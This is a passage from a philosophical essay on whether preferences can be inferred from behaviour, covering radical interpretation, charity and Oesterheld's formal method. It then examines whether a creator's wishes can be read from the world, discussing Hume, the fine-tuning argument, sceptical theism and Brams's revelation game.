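Dietrich and List defend this view by appealing to ordinary scientific practice. In other sciences, if our best theory refers to something, such as an electron, we accept that it exists unless we have a particular reason to doubt the theory. Economics is a normal science, and its best theories of decisions refer to preferences and beliefs, so we should accept that preferences exist too. It doesn't matter that nobody can observe them directly, because a science can study things beyond its direct evidence, as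 archaeologists do when they use pots to study how people lived.

Dietrich and List also see no reason to limit the evidence to choices. Sen's dinner guest may be following a rule of politeness, or she may have complicated preferences about apples that depend on who she is with. Both explanations fit her choices, but she would describe her reasons differently in each case, and one may fit her behaviour elsewhere better. Brain scans might occasionally help too.

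It is less clear that such evidence could distinguish Nora from Aron, because speaking is also a choice. If Aron always does what he least wants, he will tell us that he loves pastries, although he would much rather say that he hates them. Asking him helps only if we assume that his failures don't extend to speech.

Suppose a scanner finds a signal in both Nora's and Aron's brains that is stronger for pastry than for salad, and each of them always takes the food that produces the stronger signal. Nothing in the scan supports calling this signal a measure of liking in Nora but of disliking in Aron. If Aron's signal for pastry looked like the one other people have when they are disgusted, we would have some reason to think he dislikes pastry, but only because we already knew what disgusts other people.

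Evolutionary history doesn't settle the question either. Natural selection depends on what animals do, so a creature that wanted to starve and always failed would leave as many offspring as one that wanted to eat and succeeded, unless its backwards way of deciding used more energy. We could define what a creature wants as whatever its decision-making evolved to achieve, so that both would want to eat, but this would exclude Aron by definition rather than by evidence.

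Dietrich and List's own account of mental states also seems to exclude Aron. They are functionalists, so they identify a mental state by its role, and the role of a preference is to direct action. The state that leads Aron to pastries plays the role of a preference for pastries. To say that he really wants salad, we would need some other criterion for wanting, such as how it feels, and they leave feelings aside.

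Their argument from scientific practice gives us reason to think that Nora has preferences, but not that she has one particular set. If the wider evidence doesn't settle which set she has, they recommend the simplest theory that fits. But Mindermann and Armstrong showed that reversing every reward, along with the planner, makes the description barely longer.

### Preferences as the best interpretation

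The philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis started from how people make sense of one another. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and what he would do in other circumstances, but nothing about what he believes, wants or means. Lewis asks how the physical facts determine the mental ones, not how anyone could find out. He answers that an interpretation of Karl is correct if it more or less fits six common-sense principles that connect beliefs, desires and meanings with experience and behaviour.

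| Principle | What it requires of an interpretation |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and desires what he ought to, in our opinion, allowing for his evidence and training |
| Rationalization | his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does, ideally by making it maximise expected utility |
| Truthfulness | he and the people he talks to try to speak truly in his language, and expect this of one another |
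| Generativity | a finite and preferably simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences |
| Manifestation | what he is disposed to say normally expresses what he believes |
| Triangle | his beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours |

Under Davidson's version of charity, we look for an interpretation that makes Karl "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", by our own standards. Lewis thinks we should also allow for errors we would have made in Karl's place. If someone in 1700 swallows mercury to cure a fever, then on Lewis's view we should attribute to him a false belief about mercury rather than a wish to be poisoned. We would probably have shared that belief if we had heard only what he had heard.

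Lewis suggests that the same method of learning should lead from our evidence to our beliefs and from Karl's evidence to his beliefs. In his view, the same basic values should also lead from our beliefs to our desires and from Karl's beliefs to his desires. Both need to hold only approximately, because training can change people's values as well as their beliefs. For example, Karl may or may not have learned to like raw eel.

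Rationalization and Charity together count heavily against Aron. If he knows what he is buying, he makes the worst choice by his own ranking every morning, which violates Rationalization. We could instead suppose that he mistakes every pastry for a fruit salad and is sensibly pursuing what he wants. But this conflicts with Charity, because he has eaten hundreds of pastries and nobody with his evidence would still make that mistake. Charity also counts against the interpretation on which Nora's only desire is to do whatever she does, which satisfies Rationalization perfectly but gives her a desire that no one we know has.

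Lewis later allowed for cases like Aron's. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he argues that we should interpret a whole kind of creature at once, and gives the example of a mass-produced calculator. If a certain physical state stores a number in all the normal calculators, it stores that number in a defective one too, even if the defective one then does something strange with it. Similarly, if Aron is in a state that leads nearly everyone else to choose salad but leads him to choose pastry, he wants salad and keeps failing to take it. Other people's brains and behaviour are therefore evidence about what he wants. But such failures have to be exceptional, because if everyone were like Aron, the same state would be a desire for pastry.

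### Can two interpretations tie?

Lewis accepts that some desires are indeterminate. There may be no interpretation that satisfies every principle, only several equally good compromises. He suggests that a compulsive thief's confused desires may be like this. Nora's desires may be too, if we no longer assume that she likes pastries best. On one interpretation, she prefers salad but has a weak will, which makes her less rational. On another, she prefers pastries, which makes it harder to understand why she orders salad the evening before. If neither interpretation fits better overall, there is no fact about which she prefers.

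In "Radical Interpretation", David Lewis rejects the idea that two quite different interpretations could both satisfy all the principles of interpretation perfectly. If someone proved that the principles found so far allowed this, he says, it would show only that we hadn't yet found them all. He calls this a credo, and it is more a statement of confidence than an argument. A critic can't refute it with an example, because Lewis would count any example as evidence of a missing principle.

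Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* that radical interpretation fails if it relies on existing decision theories, because it either leaves the correct interpretation open, doesn't apply to ordinary people, or needs information that the physical facts don't provide. Lewis and Davidson both drew on Jeffrey's theory, in which even a complete ranking of propositions can fit different combinations of probabilities and desirabilities. A principle of charity could help us choose between these combinations by favouring the probabilities that the agent's evidence supports. But that choice would rest on our opinion about what she ought to believe, since her preferences can't settle it.

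Hattiangadi and Stefánsson also point out that charitable interpretation depends on the interpreter's values. If three people with different values interpret the same woman, they will reach different conclusions about what she wants. Lewis anticipated part of this complaint and asked whether we should go by an opinion we don't hold. That is a fair reply to someone who wants a neutral standard, but it doesn't explain how what she wants could be a fact about her if all three interpreters have an equal claim to be right.

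### Charity as a prior

An observer can also use charity without accepting Lewis's theory of what desires are. In Bayesian terms, charity is a prior that gives more probability to candidates whose desires resemble our own. This prior is sensible when the agent is a person, because people have similar bodies and needs and grow up depending on one another. If you see a stranger run out of a burning building, you can guess that he wants to live without a long record of his behaviour.

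The guess that he wants to avoid burning predicts that he will run from the next fire, but so does the opposite guess, that he wants to burn and always fails. Seeing him run from more fires therefore wouldn't change the odds between the two, just as more pastries didn't in Nora's case. So charity's success in predicting behaviour can't justify choosing it over this rival.

Lewis thinks that the principles help define what a desire is, so we don't need evidence to rule out a world in which everybody wanted the opposite of what they pursued, because such a world isn't possible. But an observer who treats charity only as a prior has to admit that it might be wrong about everyone.

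### Is it only a stance?

In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong concludes that an agent's preferences are not a fact about the world. Ascribing them means taking a stance, which we choose for some purpose. He builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent and working out what it ought to believe and want. We take Armstrong's stance instead to work out what someone's preferences are so that we can satisfy them.

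Armstrong thinks inferring people's preferences feels like discovering a fact because humans evolved to understand each other through empathy, and usually reach similar conclusions. Empathy makes some explanations simple for us that would be complicated for an observer without it. In the same way, "Thor is angry" once seemed a simple explanation of lightning, although it is much more complicated than electromagnetism. He says a machine that predicted all human behaviour perfectly could conclude that humans are fully rational without being wrong.

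In the discussion below the post, a commenter objects that Armstrong has confused preferences with our models of them. The commenter argues that there is a fact about which of two things is hotter, even though a temperature scale could give hotter things either higher or lower numbers and the two scales are about equally simple. Likewise, people really do like some things more than others, and an outside observer who fully understood minds would know this. Armstrong replies that a generic outside observer would not ascribe any specific set of preferences to us as an objective fact. He accepts that we have preferences in a subjective sense, which we define using empathy and reflection.

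The temperature example does show that having many models doesn't prove there is no fact of the matter. It also suggests that Aron may just be Nora measured on a reversed scale. But we can tell which of two things is hotter on any scale, because heat flows from it to the other. Armstrong can ask what plays the role of heat flow for preferences. The commenter's answer is the feeling of liking something. That feeling might settle what Nora enjoys, but it helps less with what she wants overall, because she may enjoy the pastry and still wish she had walked past the shop.

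### Agents unlike humans

Charity about beliefs applies quite widely. Dietrich and List describe a cat that goes to the kitchen when its owner is preparing food. If the cat sees or smells food in the living room instead, we can predict it will go there, because we expect it to respond to evidence much as we would. We can also guess that it wants to eat, since cats need food as we do.

Charity about desires becomes less reliable as agents become less like us. A dung beetle spends much of its life on dung, which we would rather avoid. Lewis might ask what we would want in the beetle's place, with its body and history. Presumably we would want dung, but we know this only from watching beetles. We would be inferring the beetle's desires from its behaviour, so our own values would no longer be independent evidence. If we had never seen an agent of that kind before, we could learn very little about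 its desires from our own values.

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models*, proposes a method that doesn't assume an agent shares our values. He imagines a world made of cells, each in one of a few states, and a rule that determines how the states change. A structure is a pattern in some of the cells. To judge how far it makes sense to say that a structure has a utility function u, Oesterheld uses Bayes' rule, with the structure as evidence. The likelihood of u is the probability that a roughly rational agent who wanted to maximise u would choose to put that structure there. Suppose 1,000 structures would fit in the space, and an agent who wanted to fill the neighbouring cells would choose this one half the time. An agent who wanted disorder would choose it only one time in 1,000, because all the structures increase disorder equally well. If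 the two goals start out equally probable, filling cells ends up 500 times as probable as creating disorder. He suggests a prior that favours simple utility functions, which gives little weight to contrived ones that fit only the structure in question.

This method could apply to a beetle or a machine as well as to a person. It gives mirror images a low probability because it assumes that structures tend to be good at satisfying the preferences attributed to them, and an agent who wanted the cells empty would be unlikely to choose a structure that fills them. An observer who saw only Nora's mornings and made the same assumption would think it more likely that she prefers pastries than that she prefers salad and has a weak will, since a competent salad lover would have walked past the bakery.

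Oesterheld acknowledges that the priors are subjective, and that a structure has no "true intentions" apart from its physical make-up. His probabilities are therefore weights for how much each possible goal should count when we try to give the structure what it wants, not measures of how likely we are to be right about a hidden fact.

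## Can a creator's preferences be inferred from the world?

Inferring what a creator of the world wants always requires an assumption about how good the creator is at getting it, just as Oesterheld's method does. This is harder than interpreting a beetle's behavior, because nobody has seen the creator make any other choice or met another agent like it. Philosophers argued about this inference long before Samuelson, and much of the modern debate goes back to David Hume.

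### Hume's rule

Hume's *Of a Particular Providence and of a Future State*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), is a conversation in which a friend plays the philosopher Epicurus, defending himself before the people of Athens. The friend grants that the order of the world shows that gods made it, but argues that when we know a cause only by its effect, we should attribute to it only the qualities needed to produce that effect. If a ten-ounce body rises on one side of a scale, the weight on the other side must be more than ten ounces, but we have no reason to think it is more than a hundred. Similarly, nobody could tell from one of Zeuxis's paintings that he was also a sculptor.

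By this rule, we can attribute to the gods only as much power, intelligence and benevolence as the world displays. Epicurus's accusers want to infer a just god from the world, and then infer from that god rewards and punishments that the world has not yet shown. The friend replies that if the world shows a little justice, they can infer only a little justice in its maker.

The narrator objects that we make such inferences all the time. If we see a half-finished building surrounded by bricks and tools, we conclude that builders are at work and will soon finish it. If we see one footprint on a beach, we conclude that its owner had another foot. The friend answers that these conclusions rely on what we already know about people. Alone, the footprint shows only that something of that shape pressed into the sand. We have no such knowledge of deities, so we imagine ourselves in the creator's place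 and assume it would do what we would.

This is too strict as a general rule about evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Arguments for God's Existence* points out that Newton observed a tiny part of the universe and concluded that all matter everywhere attracts all other matter. We can also learn more from the scale than Hume's friend allows. If the shop has only five-ounce and 200-ounce weights and uses one at a time, the rising body shows that the weight on the other side is 200 ounces. We can infer more than the effect alone shows when we know something about the possible causes. Experience of many creators might show that those who make orderly worlds are usually kind, but nobody has that experience.

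At the end, Hume's narrator raises a deeper doubt, that we may be unable to infer anything about the cause of the universe if the universe is unlike anything else we have seen.

### Is the creator good?

In part XI of Hume's *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion* (1779), a character called Philo imagines someone who has never seen the world but is convinced that a very good, wise and powerful being made it. This person would expect a better world than ours. On seeing ours, he might keep his belief if he had solid grounds for it, and suppose that the creator had reasons he couldn't understand. But someone who had no prior opinion of the creator, and had to form one from the world alone, would find no reason to think the creator good.

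Suppose there are only two possible creators, a good one and one that doesn't care about good or evil, and that the indifferent one is ten times as likely to make a world with this much suffering. An observer who starts out 99 per cent sure that the creator is good will be 91 per cent sure after seeing the world. Another who starts at 50 per cent will end at 9 per cent, and the two disagree because they started with different beliefs.

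Philo compares the world to a house where every room is noisy, dark, and too hot or too cold. Even if the architect proved that moving any single door would make things worse, we would still blame him, because a skilled and well-meaning architect would have planned the whole house differently. Philo allows that a good creator may have faced constraints we don't know about, which might, for example, have made animals' capacity for pain unavoidable. The world is therefore consistent with a good creator, but Philo denies that we can infer one from it.

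Philo then lists four possibilities: the source of the world is perfectly good, perfectly malicious, divided between goodness and malice, or neither good nor malicious. The mixture of good and bad in the world counts against the first two, and the steadiness of its laws counts against a struggle between opposing powers. He concludes that the source of the world probably cares no more about good and ill than about heat and cold.

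Another character, Cleanthes, has just proposed a creator that this list leaves out. It is good but has limited power, and it accepts some evils to avoid worse ones. Such a creator could also produce a mixed world with steady laws. To choose between it and an indifferent creator, we would need to know what other worlds the creator could have made.

### The fine-tuning argument

The best-known modern argument for a creator starts from physics. The laws of nature contain constants, such as the strengths of forces and the masses of particles, and the universe also began in a particular state. Defenders of the argument say that life could exist only if these numbers fell within a tiny part of their possible range. Donahue (2024), in *Divine psychology and cosmic fine-tuning*, sets out a version by Luke Barnes:

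1. If some evidence is much more likely on one theory than on another, it strongly supports the first theory over the second.
2. If naturalism is true, so that there is no God, a universe that permits life is extremely unlikely.
3. If God exists, a universe that permits life is not extremely unlikely.
4. Therefore, the existence of such a universe strongly supports God's existence over naturalism.

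Barnes estimates the probability in the second premise at 1 in 10¹³⁶. Others dispute this figure, but Donahue grants it in order to focus on the third premise, which concerns a creator's preferences.

The argument needs that premise because improbable things often happen by chance. In an example Donahue borrows from the philosopher Michael Rota, you are playing poker, and your first three hands are worthless while the dealer's are royal flushes in hearts, diamonds and spades. If each hand comes from a full, shuffled pack, your exact three hands are as improbable as the dealer's, at about 1 in 1.8 × 10¹⁹. You suspect the dealer of cheating because you know that cheats want royal flushes. If you knew nothing about what cheats want, the dealer's hands would be no more suspicious than yours.

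Critics say this is our position with a creator. The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that we have to show that the evidence is more probable given design than given chance, and that we know less about how to show this the less the designer resembles a human. Graham Oppy doubts that we can conclude much about a universe just from knowing that it has an intelligent designer. Jan Narveson says that whatever the universe was like, a super-creator could have made it. Donahue expresses their worry by saying that perhaps the creator likes universes with a single iron atom.

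Neil Manson adds that an all-powerful God could make minds without bodies, or keep creatures alive by miracle in a universe whose laws are hostile to life. If we have no idea which universe God would prefer, we might estimate the probability of one like ours by dividing the number of finely tuned, life-permitting options by the total number of options. That total is enormous, and we may have no idea how enormous. Donahue calls this family of criticisms the divine psychology objection.

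### What one world leaves open

We don't know what a creator's options were, how it described them, what it believed, how it decided or whether its preferences were stable. Even if we knew nearly all of this, we could infer little from one choice. Suppose the creator had n possible worlds to choose from, ranked them without ties, and took the one it liked best. Our world must be first in its ranking, but the other n − 1 could be in any order, so (n − 1)! rankings remain possible, or about 9 × 10¹⁵⁵ if there were a hundred worlds.

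These orderings include creators who love life and creators who don't. Suppose there were ten possible worlds, five of them with life, and the creator chose ours. If all the remaining orderings are equally probable, there is only a 4 in 9 chance that its second favourite contains life, because four of the other nine worlds do. To infer a taste for life, we have to assume beforehand that a creator who likes one world with life will probably like others with life. This is a reasonable assumption about people, who usually like things for features that other things share, but we also have to know which feature of our world the creator liked.

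Our world contains life, but it also contains black holes, hydrogen and a lot of empty space. It is like the boxed lunch with the aubergine sandwich and the cookie, except that we can't see the other worlds a creator could have chosen. Donahue uses an example from the philosopher Philip Goff. The strong nuclear force has a value of 0.007, and Goff imagines that a value of 0.009 would have produced a universe with exactly 10⁸⁰ neutrons. We could call that universe fine-tuned for having 10⁸⁰ neutrons. At a fine enough level of detail, every universe is fine-tuned for something, so the fact that ours permits life doesn't show that life was the aim.

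We are just as uncertain about which universes the creator could have made. If only one was possible, we learn no more about the creator's preferences from its existence than we learn about a person's from seeing them take the only apple in a bowl. If the creator could have made other universes with life and less suffering, the choice of ours would be evidence that the creator isn't kind. Treating creation as many choices, one for each physical constant, doesn't help, because we still see only one value of each constant, and the creator may have cared only about how the constants worked together.

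A creator may also have misjudged what its universe would contain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Hume's suggestions that flaws in nature might point to an amateur designer or a committee. An amateur may not have made the world it wanted, and a committee may have settled on a compromise that no member liked best. The creator may instead decide as Aron does, in which case our world is the one it likes least. We also cannot check whether its preferences have changed since it made the world. Hume remarks in a note to the *Enquiry* that we do not even have evidence that the same creative power will continue to act.

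### What if the stars spelled out a creed?

Some defenders of the fine-tuning argument reply that this scepticism would rule out too much. John Hawthorne and Yoaav Isaacs ask what a sceptic would say about spectacular evidence. Donahue's examples include the opening of the Gospel of John written on every molecule, and stars that rearrange themselves to spell out the Nicene Creed, a Christian statement of belief, in English. If we saw this, it would be absurd to say that nobody knows what a creator would write in the stars. Roger White argues more generally that if we had no clue about a creator's likely preferences, nothing it did could be evidence that it existed.

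Manson answers that a sceptic can doubt one claim about what God would do without doubting all of them. Donahue agrees in general, but says it depends on the reason for the doubt. Manson also argues that God's mind is too different from ours for us to judge what God would create. If this prevents us from estimating the probability of a life-permitting universe, it should also prevent us from estimating that of a message in the stars. Counting God's options has the same problem, because the creed is one of countless ways God could reveal himself.

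This is a good reply to anyone who claims we can't know anything about a creator's preferences, but it doesn't show that a creator would probably want life. Donahue accepts this and says defenders still have to give a reason to think the probability isn't tiny.

The example also relies heavily on our knowledge of people, who write creeds to tell others what they believe and write in English for readers of English. We would interpret the message in the stars by comparing it with millions of texts whose authors we understand. The constants of physics are not written in a language, and we have never seen anyone set such constants.

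### Is a very small chance enough?

Hawthorne and Isaacs's second reply is that even if we are very unsure what God wants, the chance that God is interested in things like quasars and physics must be greater than 1 in 10¹²⁰, one estimate of the probability of fine-tuning by chance. Barnes's estimate of that probability is lower, 1 in 10¹³⁶, so the argument would work even if God were less likely to have such interests. If the probability that a creator would want life were one in a billion, a universe like ours would be 10¹²⁷ times as likely with a creator as without one.

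Manson criticises this kind of offer in *How not to be generous to fine-tuning sceptics* (2018). Defenders present one in a billion as a generous concession that only a very stubborn sceptic would refuse, but sceptics object that defenders haven't justified any number. Manson says it would be more generous to explain why we should expect God to create a physical universe with life in it.

Donahue also rejects the step from "very unlikely by chance" to "more likely with God". His own chance of winning the lottery is tiny, but it is no higher if God exists, because we have no reason to think that God favours him over the other players. Barnes tries to defend the step by counting the reasons a designer might have for making a universe. If there are n equally likely reasons, and one of them is to bring about life, the probability of a universe with life is at least 1/n. Even with 10⁹⁰ reasons,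 this would be 10⁴⁶ times the probability by chance. Donahue replies that there are infinitely many possible reasons, such as making exactly three electrons, or setting one constant just outside the range that permits life.

An infinite list of goals doesn't prove the sceptic right either. The observer can't give infinitely many separate goals the same probability, because the probabilities have to add up to one, so she has to favour some over others. Suppose she gives the goals probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, in the order they are listed. Life then has a probability above 1 in 10¹³⁶ if it is among the first 451 goals, and below that if it comes later.

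She might order the goals by simplicity, as in the argument about Nora, and halve a goal's probability for each extra bit in its description. The description of life then has to fit into about 450 bits, or 56 characters of ordinary computer text. The English word "life" is much shorter than that, but English has a short word for it because its speakers care about living things. In a language with words only for particles and forces, a description of life might take thousands of bits. So whether the chance is large enough depends on which language we choose before looking at the world.

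Still, it is hard to be confident that the probability is below 1 in 10¹³⁶. Someone who isn't sure which language or list to use should give some weight to those in which life ranks high. If she gives them even a one in a million chance, and life has a one in a million chance under them, the result is 1 in 10¹², far more than the argument needs. This is the best case for Hawthorne and Isaacs. A sceptic can resist it only by refusing to assign such probabilities, or by finding alternatives to a creator that make life just as probable.

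Even if the argument supports a creator, it may not show what the creator wants. Suppose we are certain a creator exists but think there is a one in a billion chance that it wants life. It may have some other goal that produces life as a by-product. For example, a creator who wanted stars might need many of the same constants as life does.

| Share of other goals that would produce life anyway | Probability that the creator wanted life, once we see life |
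|---|---|
| 1 in 10¹³⁶ | almost 100% |
| 1 in a billion | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |

In every row, a universe with life is vastly more likely with a creator than by chance, so the evidence for a creator is strong. But in the last row, life was almost certainly a by-product of another goal. If life can be a by-product, more of the goals a creator might have lead to our universe. This strengthens the case for a creator but makes it harder to tell which goal the creator had.

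### Putting the goal into the hypothesis

Jason Waller suggests avoiding the problem by testing a more specific hypothesis, that there is a God who wants intelligent life to evolve in our universe. He compares this to a detective considering whether Smith murdered Charles, not just whether Smith did something at the crime scene. If God is all-powerful and wants intelligent life to evolve, it certainly will, so the evidence fits the hypothesis perfectly.

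Donahue replies that this moves the uncertainty into the prior:

P(God exists and wants life) = P(God exists) · P(God wants life, if God exists)

Suppose the probability that God exists is 1/2, and the probability that such a God wants life is one in a billion. The hypothesis that God exists has a prior probability of 1/2 and gives our universe a probability of at least one in a billion. The hypothesis that God exists and wants life has a prior probability of one in two billion and gives our universe a probability of 1. Multiplying the two numbers gives at least one in two billion for the first hypothesis and exactly one in two billion for the second, so adding the goal doesn't make the product larger. If we don't know how likely God is to want life, we don't know the prior probability of the second hypothesis.

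We could explain your worthless poker hands in the same way, by supposing that a cheat wanted you to have exactly those cards. That would explain the hands perfectly, but we would dismiss it because we know of no reason why anyone would want you to have them. The detective can start with a murder hypothesis because we already know that people commit murder and what motives they tend to have.

### Is life objectively valuable?

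The reply Donahue accepts is Rota's, which tries to show why a creator would want life rather than three iron atoms. Rota argues that the existence of embodied persons is a great good, which gives anyone who could create them a powerful reason to do so. We can't see a similarly powerful reason to make three iron atoms. If we can see a powerful reason for an agent to do something, and no comparable reason against it, we should think there is a reasonable chance the agent will do it.

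Donahue says the argument doesn't require certainty that anything is objectively valuable. If we give objective value a one in a billion chance of existing, and a designer a one in a billion chance of making life if it does, the combined probability is 1 in 10¹⁸. This is still 10¹¹⁸ times Barnes's figure.

But a creator might know that life is valuable and not care. It might find three iron atoms beautiful instead. Donahue admits that it is hard to say exactly where this objection goes wrong, and offers another thought experiment. The physicists Stephen Hsu and Anthony Zee have considered how a designer might leave a message in the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe. Donahue thinks that if we found the first thousand digits of π there, we would infer an intelligence, because π is objectively significant. He thinks we wouldn't worry that the designer might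 not care about mathematics, and concludes that we needn't worry about whether a designer cares about life.

The π example is persuasive, but we already expect intelligent beings who send messages to use mathematics that others would recognise. Expecting a creator to value what is good is a form of Lewis's charity, but we can't support it by pointing to a shared human nature, as we can with people. We can appeal only to the idea that reason leads any intelligent being, including a creator, towards the good, and the constants of physics are not evidence for that idea.

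Other defenders make God perfectly good by definition. Robin Collins argues that such a God could well create conscious beings, because they add to the moral and aesthetic value of the world. This makes the third premise more plausible, but has the same drawback as Waller's reply. The observer now needs a prior probability for a perfectly good creator, as opposed to one with other preferences.

Perfect goodness may not determine what God would create either. Manson argues that if God already has infinite value, adding creatures to the world can't increase the total value, so God has no reason to make them. Donahue replies that God might create people for their own sake, rather than to increase the total. Manson also asks why God would give creatures bodies. Neil Sinhababu suggests that God could have chosen laws under which even two electrons have minds and fall in love, with no need for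 fine-tuning.

Donahue replies that we can take the laws connecting minds and bodies as given, since neither theism nor naturalism leads us to expect those particular laws. Given these laws, a God who wants conscious beings has to fine-tune the universe. This reply limits God's options to universes where minds need something like a brain. That is justified only if a creator who wanted minds was at least as likely to choose such laws as they were to hold under naturalism. Sinhababu thinks a creator would have chosen laws that make it easier for minds to exist. Donahue answers that we can't judge whether a world where anything can have a mind would be better or worse.

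None of these replies derives a creator's preferences from the world alone. We could learn something from a message like the creed, but only by using what we know about writers. Hawthorne and Isaacs need a prior that gives life more than a negligible chance, Waller includes the preference in the hypothesis, and Rota derives it from a view about value. Given any one of these assumptions, the existence of life can raise the probability of a creator who wants it.

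### Divine indifference

Even if a creator would want life, fine-tuning may not be evidence for one. We already knew that life exists, and physicists have since discovered that the laws are strict, meaning that few settings of the constants and initial conditions permit life. Jonathan Weisberg argues that this discovery is irrelevant, because a designer who wants life could make it under strict or lax laws, and we have no idea which it would prefer. Dorst and Dorst's *Splitting the (In)Difference* sets out his argument and White's reply.

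Suppose there are two possible sets of laws, each with 1,000 settings. Under the strict laws, one setting permits life, and under the lax laws, 500 do. If there is no designer and every universe is equally likely, learning that life exists leaves 501 possible universes, only one of which has strict laws. Weisberg thinks that if there is a designer who wants life, we should also treat these 501 universes as equally likely. The probability of strict laws is then 1 in 501 with or without a designer, so discovering that the laws are strict is not evidence for or against a designer.

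White's reply, as Dorst and Dorst develop it, is that the designer might choose the laws first and then adjust the settings to allow life. If we have no idea which laws it would prefer, we should treat the two sets of laws as equally likely. Dorst and Dorst compare the designer to a novelist who wants the hero to overcome some challenge. We shouldn't expect the challenge to be easy, because the novelist can make the hero succeed however hard it is.

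| Assumption | Probability of strict laws, given life |
|---|---|
| no designer, all 501 universes equally likely | 0.2% |
| designer, all 501 universes equally likely (Weisberg) | 0.2% |
| designer, both sets of laws equally likely (White) | 50% |
| designer, 99% sure that Weisberg is right and 1% that White is | 0.7% |

In the last row, discovering strict laws multiplies the odds of a designer by about 3.5, even though we are nearly sure that Weisberg is right. Dorst and Dorst use this to argue that anyone unsure which of the two assumptions is correct should treat strict laws as evidence for design. On one estimate of how strict our laws are, about 1 in 10⁵³ random settings would permit life. They calculate that a credence of just over 2 in 10⁵³ in White's assumption would then be enough, which is less than the probability of 175 heads in a row.

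However, small credences can also weaken the case for design. Suppose we give a 1 per cent chance to some unknown principle that steers the universe towards life without a designer, whatever its laws are. Suppose also that, given this principle and life, we consider both sets of laws equally likely. Without a designer, the probability of strict laws then also rises to 0.7 per cent, and the evidence for design disappears. Dorst and Dorst assume we can be sure enough that, without a designer, every universe with life is equally likely, but with figures like 1 in 10⁵³, we would have to be almost perfectly certain of this.

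Weisberg and White disagree about how the designer decides. Dorst and Dorst say that White's assumption is more plausible for a designer who intervenes as events unfold, and Weisberg's for one who picks a complete universe and leaves it alone. Both assume that the designer wants life, so we can't infer from strict laws whether it does.

### Can we know a creator's aims but not its reasons for allowing evil?

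Many people who believe in a good God respond to the problem of evil with sceptical theism, the view that God may know of goods and connections that we can't understand. We see no reason why God would allow a child to die of cancer, but on this view our failure to see a reason is weak evidence that there is none. The sceptical theist resembles Philo's first observer, who kept his belief despite his disappointment.

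The fine-tuning argument seems to need the opposite attitude, since it relies on the claims that we can see that life is good and that God would therefore have a decent chance of creating it. But if there may be unknown goods that justify cancer, there may also be unknown goods that God could get only by leaving the universe empty. Manson concludes that sceptical theists should find God's choices about what to create as mysterious as the choice to allow evil. Donahue (2024), in *Sceptical theism undermines the fine-tuning argument. Mostly*, agrees that the usual arguments for sceptical theism undercut the fine-tuning argument, and rejects three recent attempts to reconcile the two.

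He makes an exception for Kirk Durston's argument that we can't tell what would have happened if an event in history had gone differently, because each event affects more and more later ones. Someone who accepts this can claim to know what God values, including life, without knowing whether a particular disaster led to something better. Donahue thinks this argument even supports fine-tuning. But it explains only why we can't judge single events. Philo's complaint was about the design of the world as a whole, and an all-powerful creator could have chosen laws under which animals felt no pain.

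Another way to be consistent is to claim only limited ignorance. Suppose we put the probability that a good creator would make a universe with life between 1 and 99 per cent, and do the same for the probability that it would allow as much suffering as we see. On Barnes's figure, life is then at least 10¹³⁴ times as likely with this creator as by chance, while suffering counts against the creator by a factor of at most 100. So a believer can be quite unsure about God's reasons and still use the fine-tuning argument, but can't dismiss suffering as irrelevant. Complete ignorance would remove both the objection from suffering and the fine-tuning argument.

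The enormous number supports the good creator only when the alternative is chance. A creator who wanted life but didn't care whether living things suffer would also set the constants to permit life, so fine-tuning favours neither creator, while suffering favours the indifferent one by up to 100 to one. An observer who still thinks the creator is good must have had some other reason.

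## Can the supposed wishes of a creator guide our choices?

Someone who can't infer a creator's wishes from the world can still assume some and work out what follows. Game theorists openly make this kind of assumption when they write down a player's payoffs. Other arguments start from a fact about us, such as our existence, which makes it easy to mistake an assumed wish for one we have discovered.

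### A god who would rather stay hidden

In *The revelation game*, Brams (2011) imagines a superior being that either reveals itself or stays hidden, and a person who either believes in it or doesn't. The being mainly wants the person to believe, but also prefers to stay hidden. She mainly wants evidence that confirms her belief or unbelief, but also prefers to believe. The table ranks each player's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the being's number first.

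| | She believes | She doesn't believe |
|---|---|---|
| It reveals itself | 3, 4 | 1, 1 |
| It stays hidden | 4, 2 | 2, 3 |

The being does better by staying hidden, whether or not she believes. If she knows this, she expects no revelation, and her best response is not to believe. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. Both would prefer revelation with belief, but once she believed, the being would gain by hiding again.

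Brams admits that the being's wishes are hard to discern. He justifies its second goal by saying that it can test people's faith only by remaining inscrutable, and he invites readers who disagree to try other goals. The result changes easily with the players' goals. If the being's second goal is to make itself known, it always does better by revealing itself, and the person believes. *The Revelation Game*, by a writer called mathew, keeps Brams's being but changes the person's goals. She now wants evidence that the being exists, gets none because it stays silent, and settles for believing without evidence. mathew also objects that the being stays hidden only because the rules make staying hidden one of its goals.

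Now suppose we start from the outcome instead. The being is hidden, the person doesn't believe, and we want to infer what the being wants. There are 24 strict orderings of the four outcomes. In 12 of them, staying hidden is the being's best reply to an unbeliever. In six of those 12, it also prefers to stay hidden from a believer, so it hides whatever she does. These are four of the 24 possible beings:

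| What the being wants | With an unbeliever | With a believer |
|---|---|---|
| mainly belief, then to stay hidden (Brams) | hides | hides |
| mainly unbelief, then to stay hidden | hides | hides |
| people to believe only if they have evidence | hides | reveals itself |
| mainly belief, then to make itself known | reveals itself | reveals itself |

An unbeliever who has seen no revelation can rule out only the last of these. If she started with all 24 orderings equally probable, the silence would even be evidence against a being that wants her to believe while it stays hidden. That preference appears in half of the 24 orderings, but in only four of the 12 that fit the silence. This conclusion depends on the equal prior, which she has no particular reason to adopt.

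She also has to assume how the being decides. Brams considers a second version in which the players start from some outcome and take turns changing their choices, looking ahead before each move. Suppose the being starts out hidden and she does not believe. If it reveals itself, she will begin to believe, since that takes her from her worst outcome to her best. The being will then stay visible, because she would stop believing if it hid again. Revealing itself is worthwhile because the being ends up with its second-best outcome instead of its third. A being with the same goals would therefore stay hidden under one decision rule and reveal itself under another.

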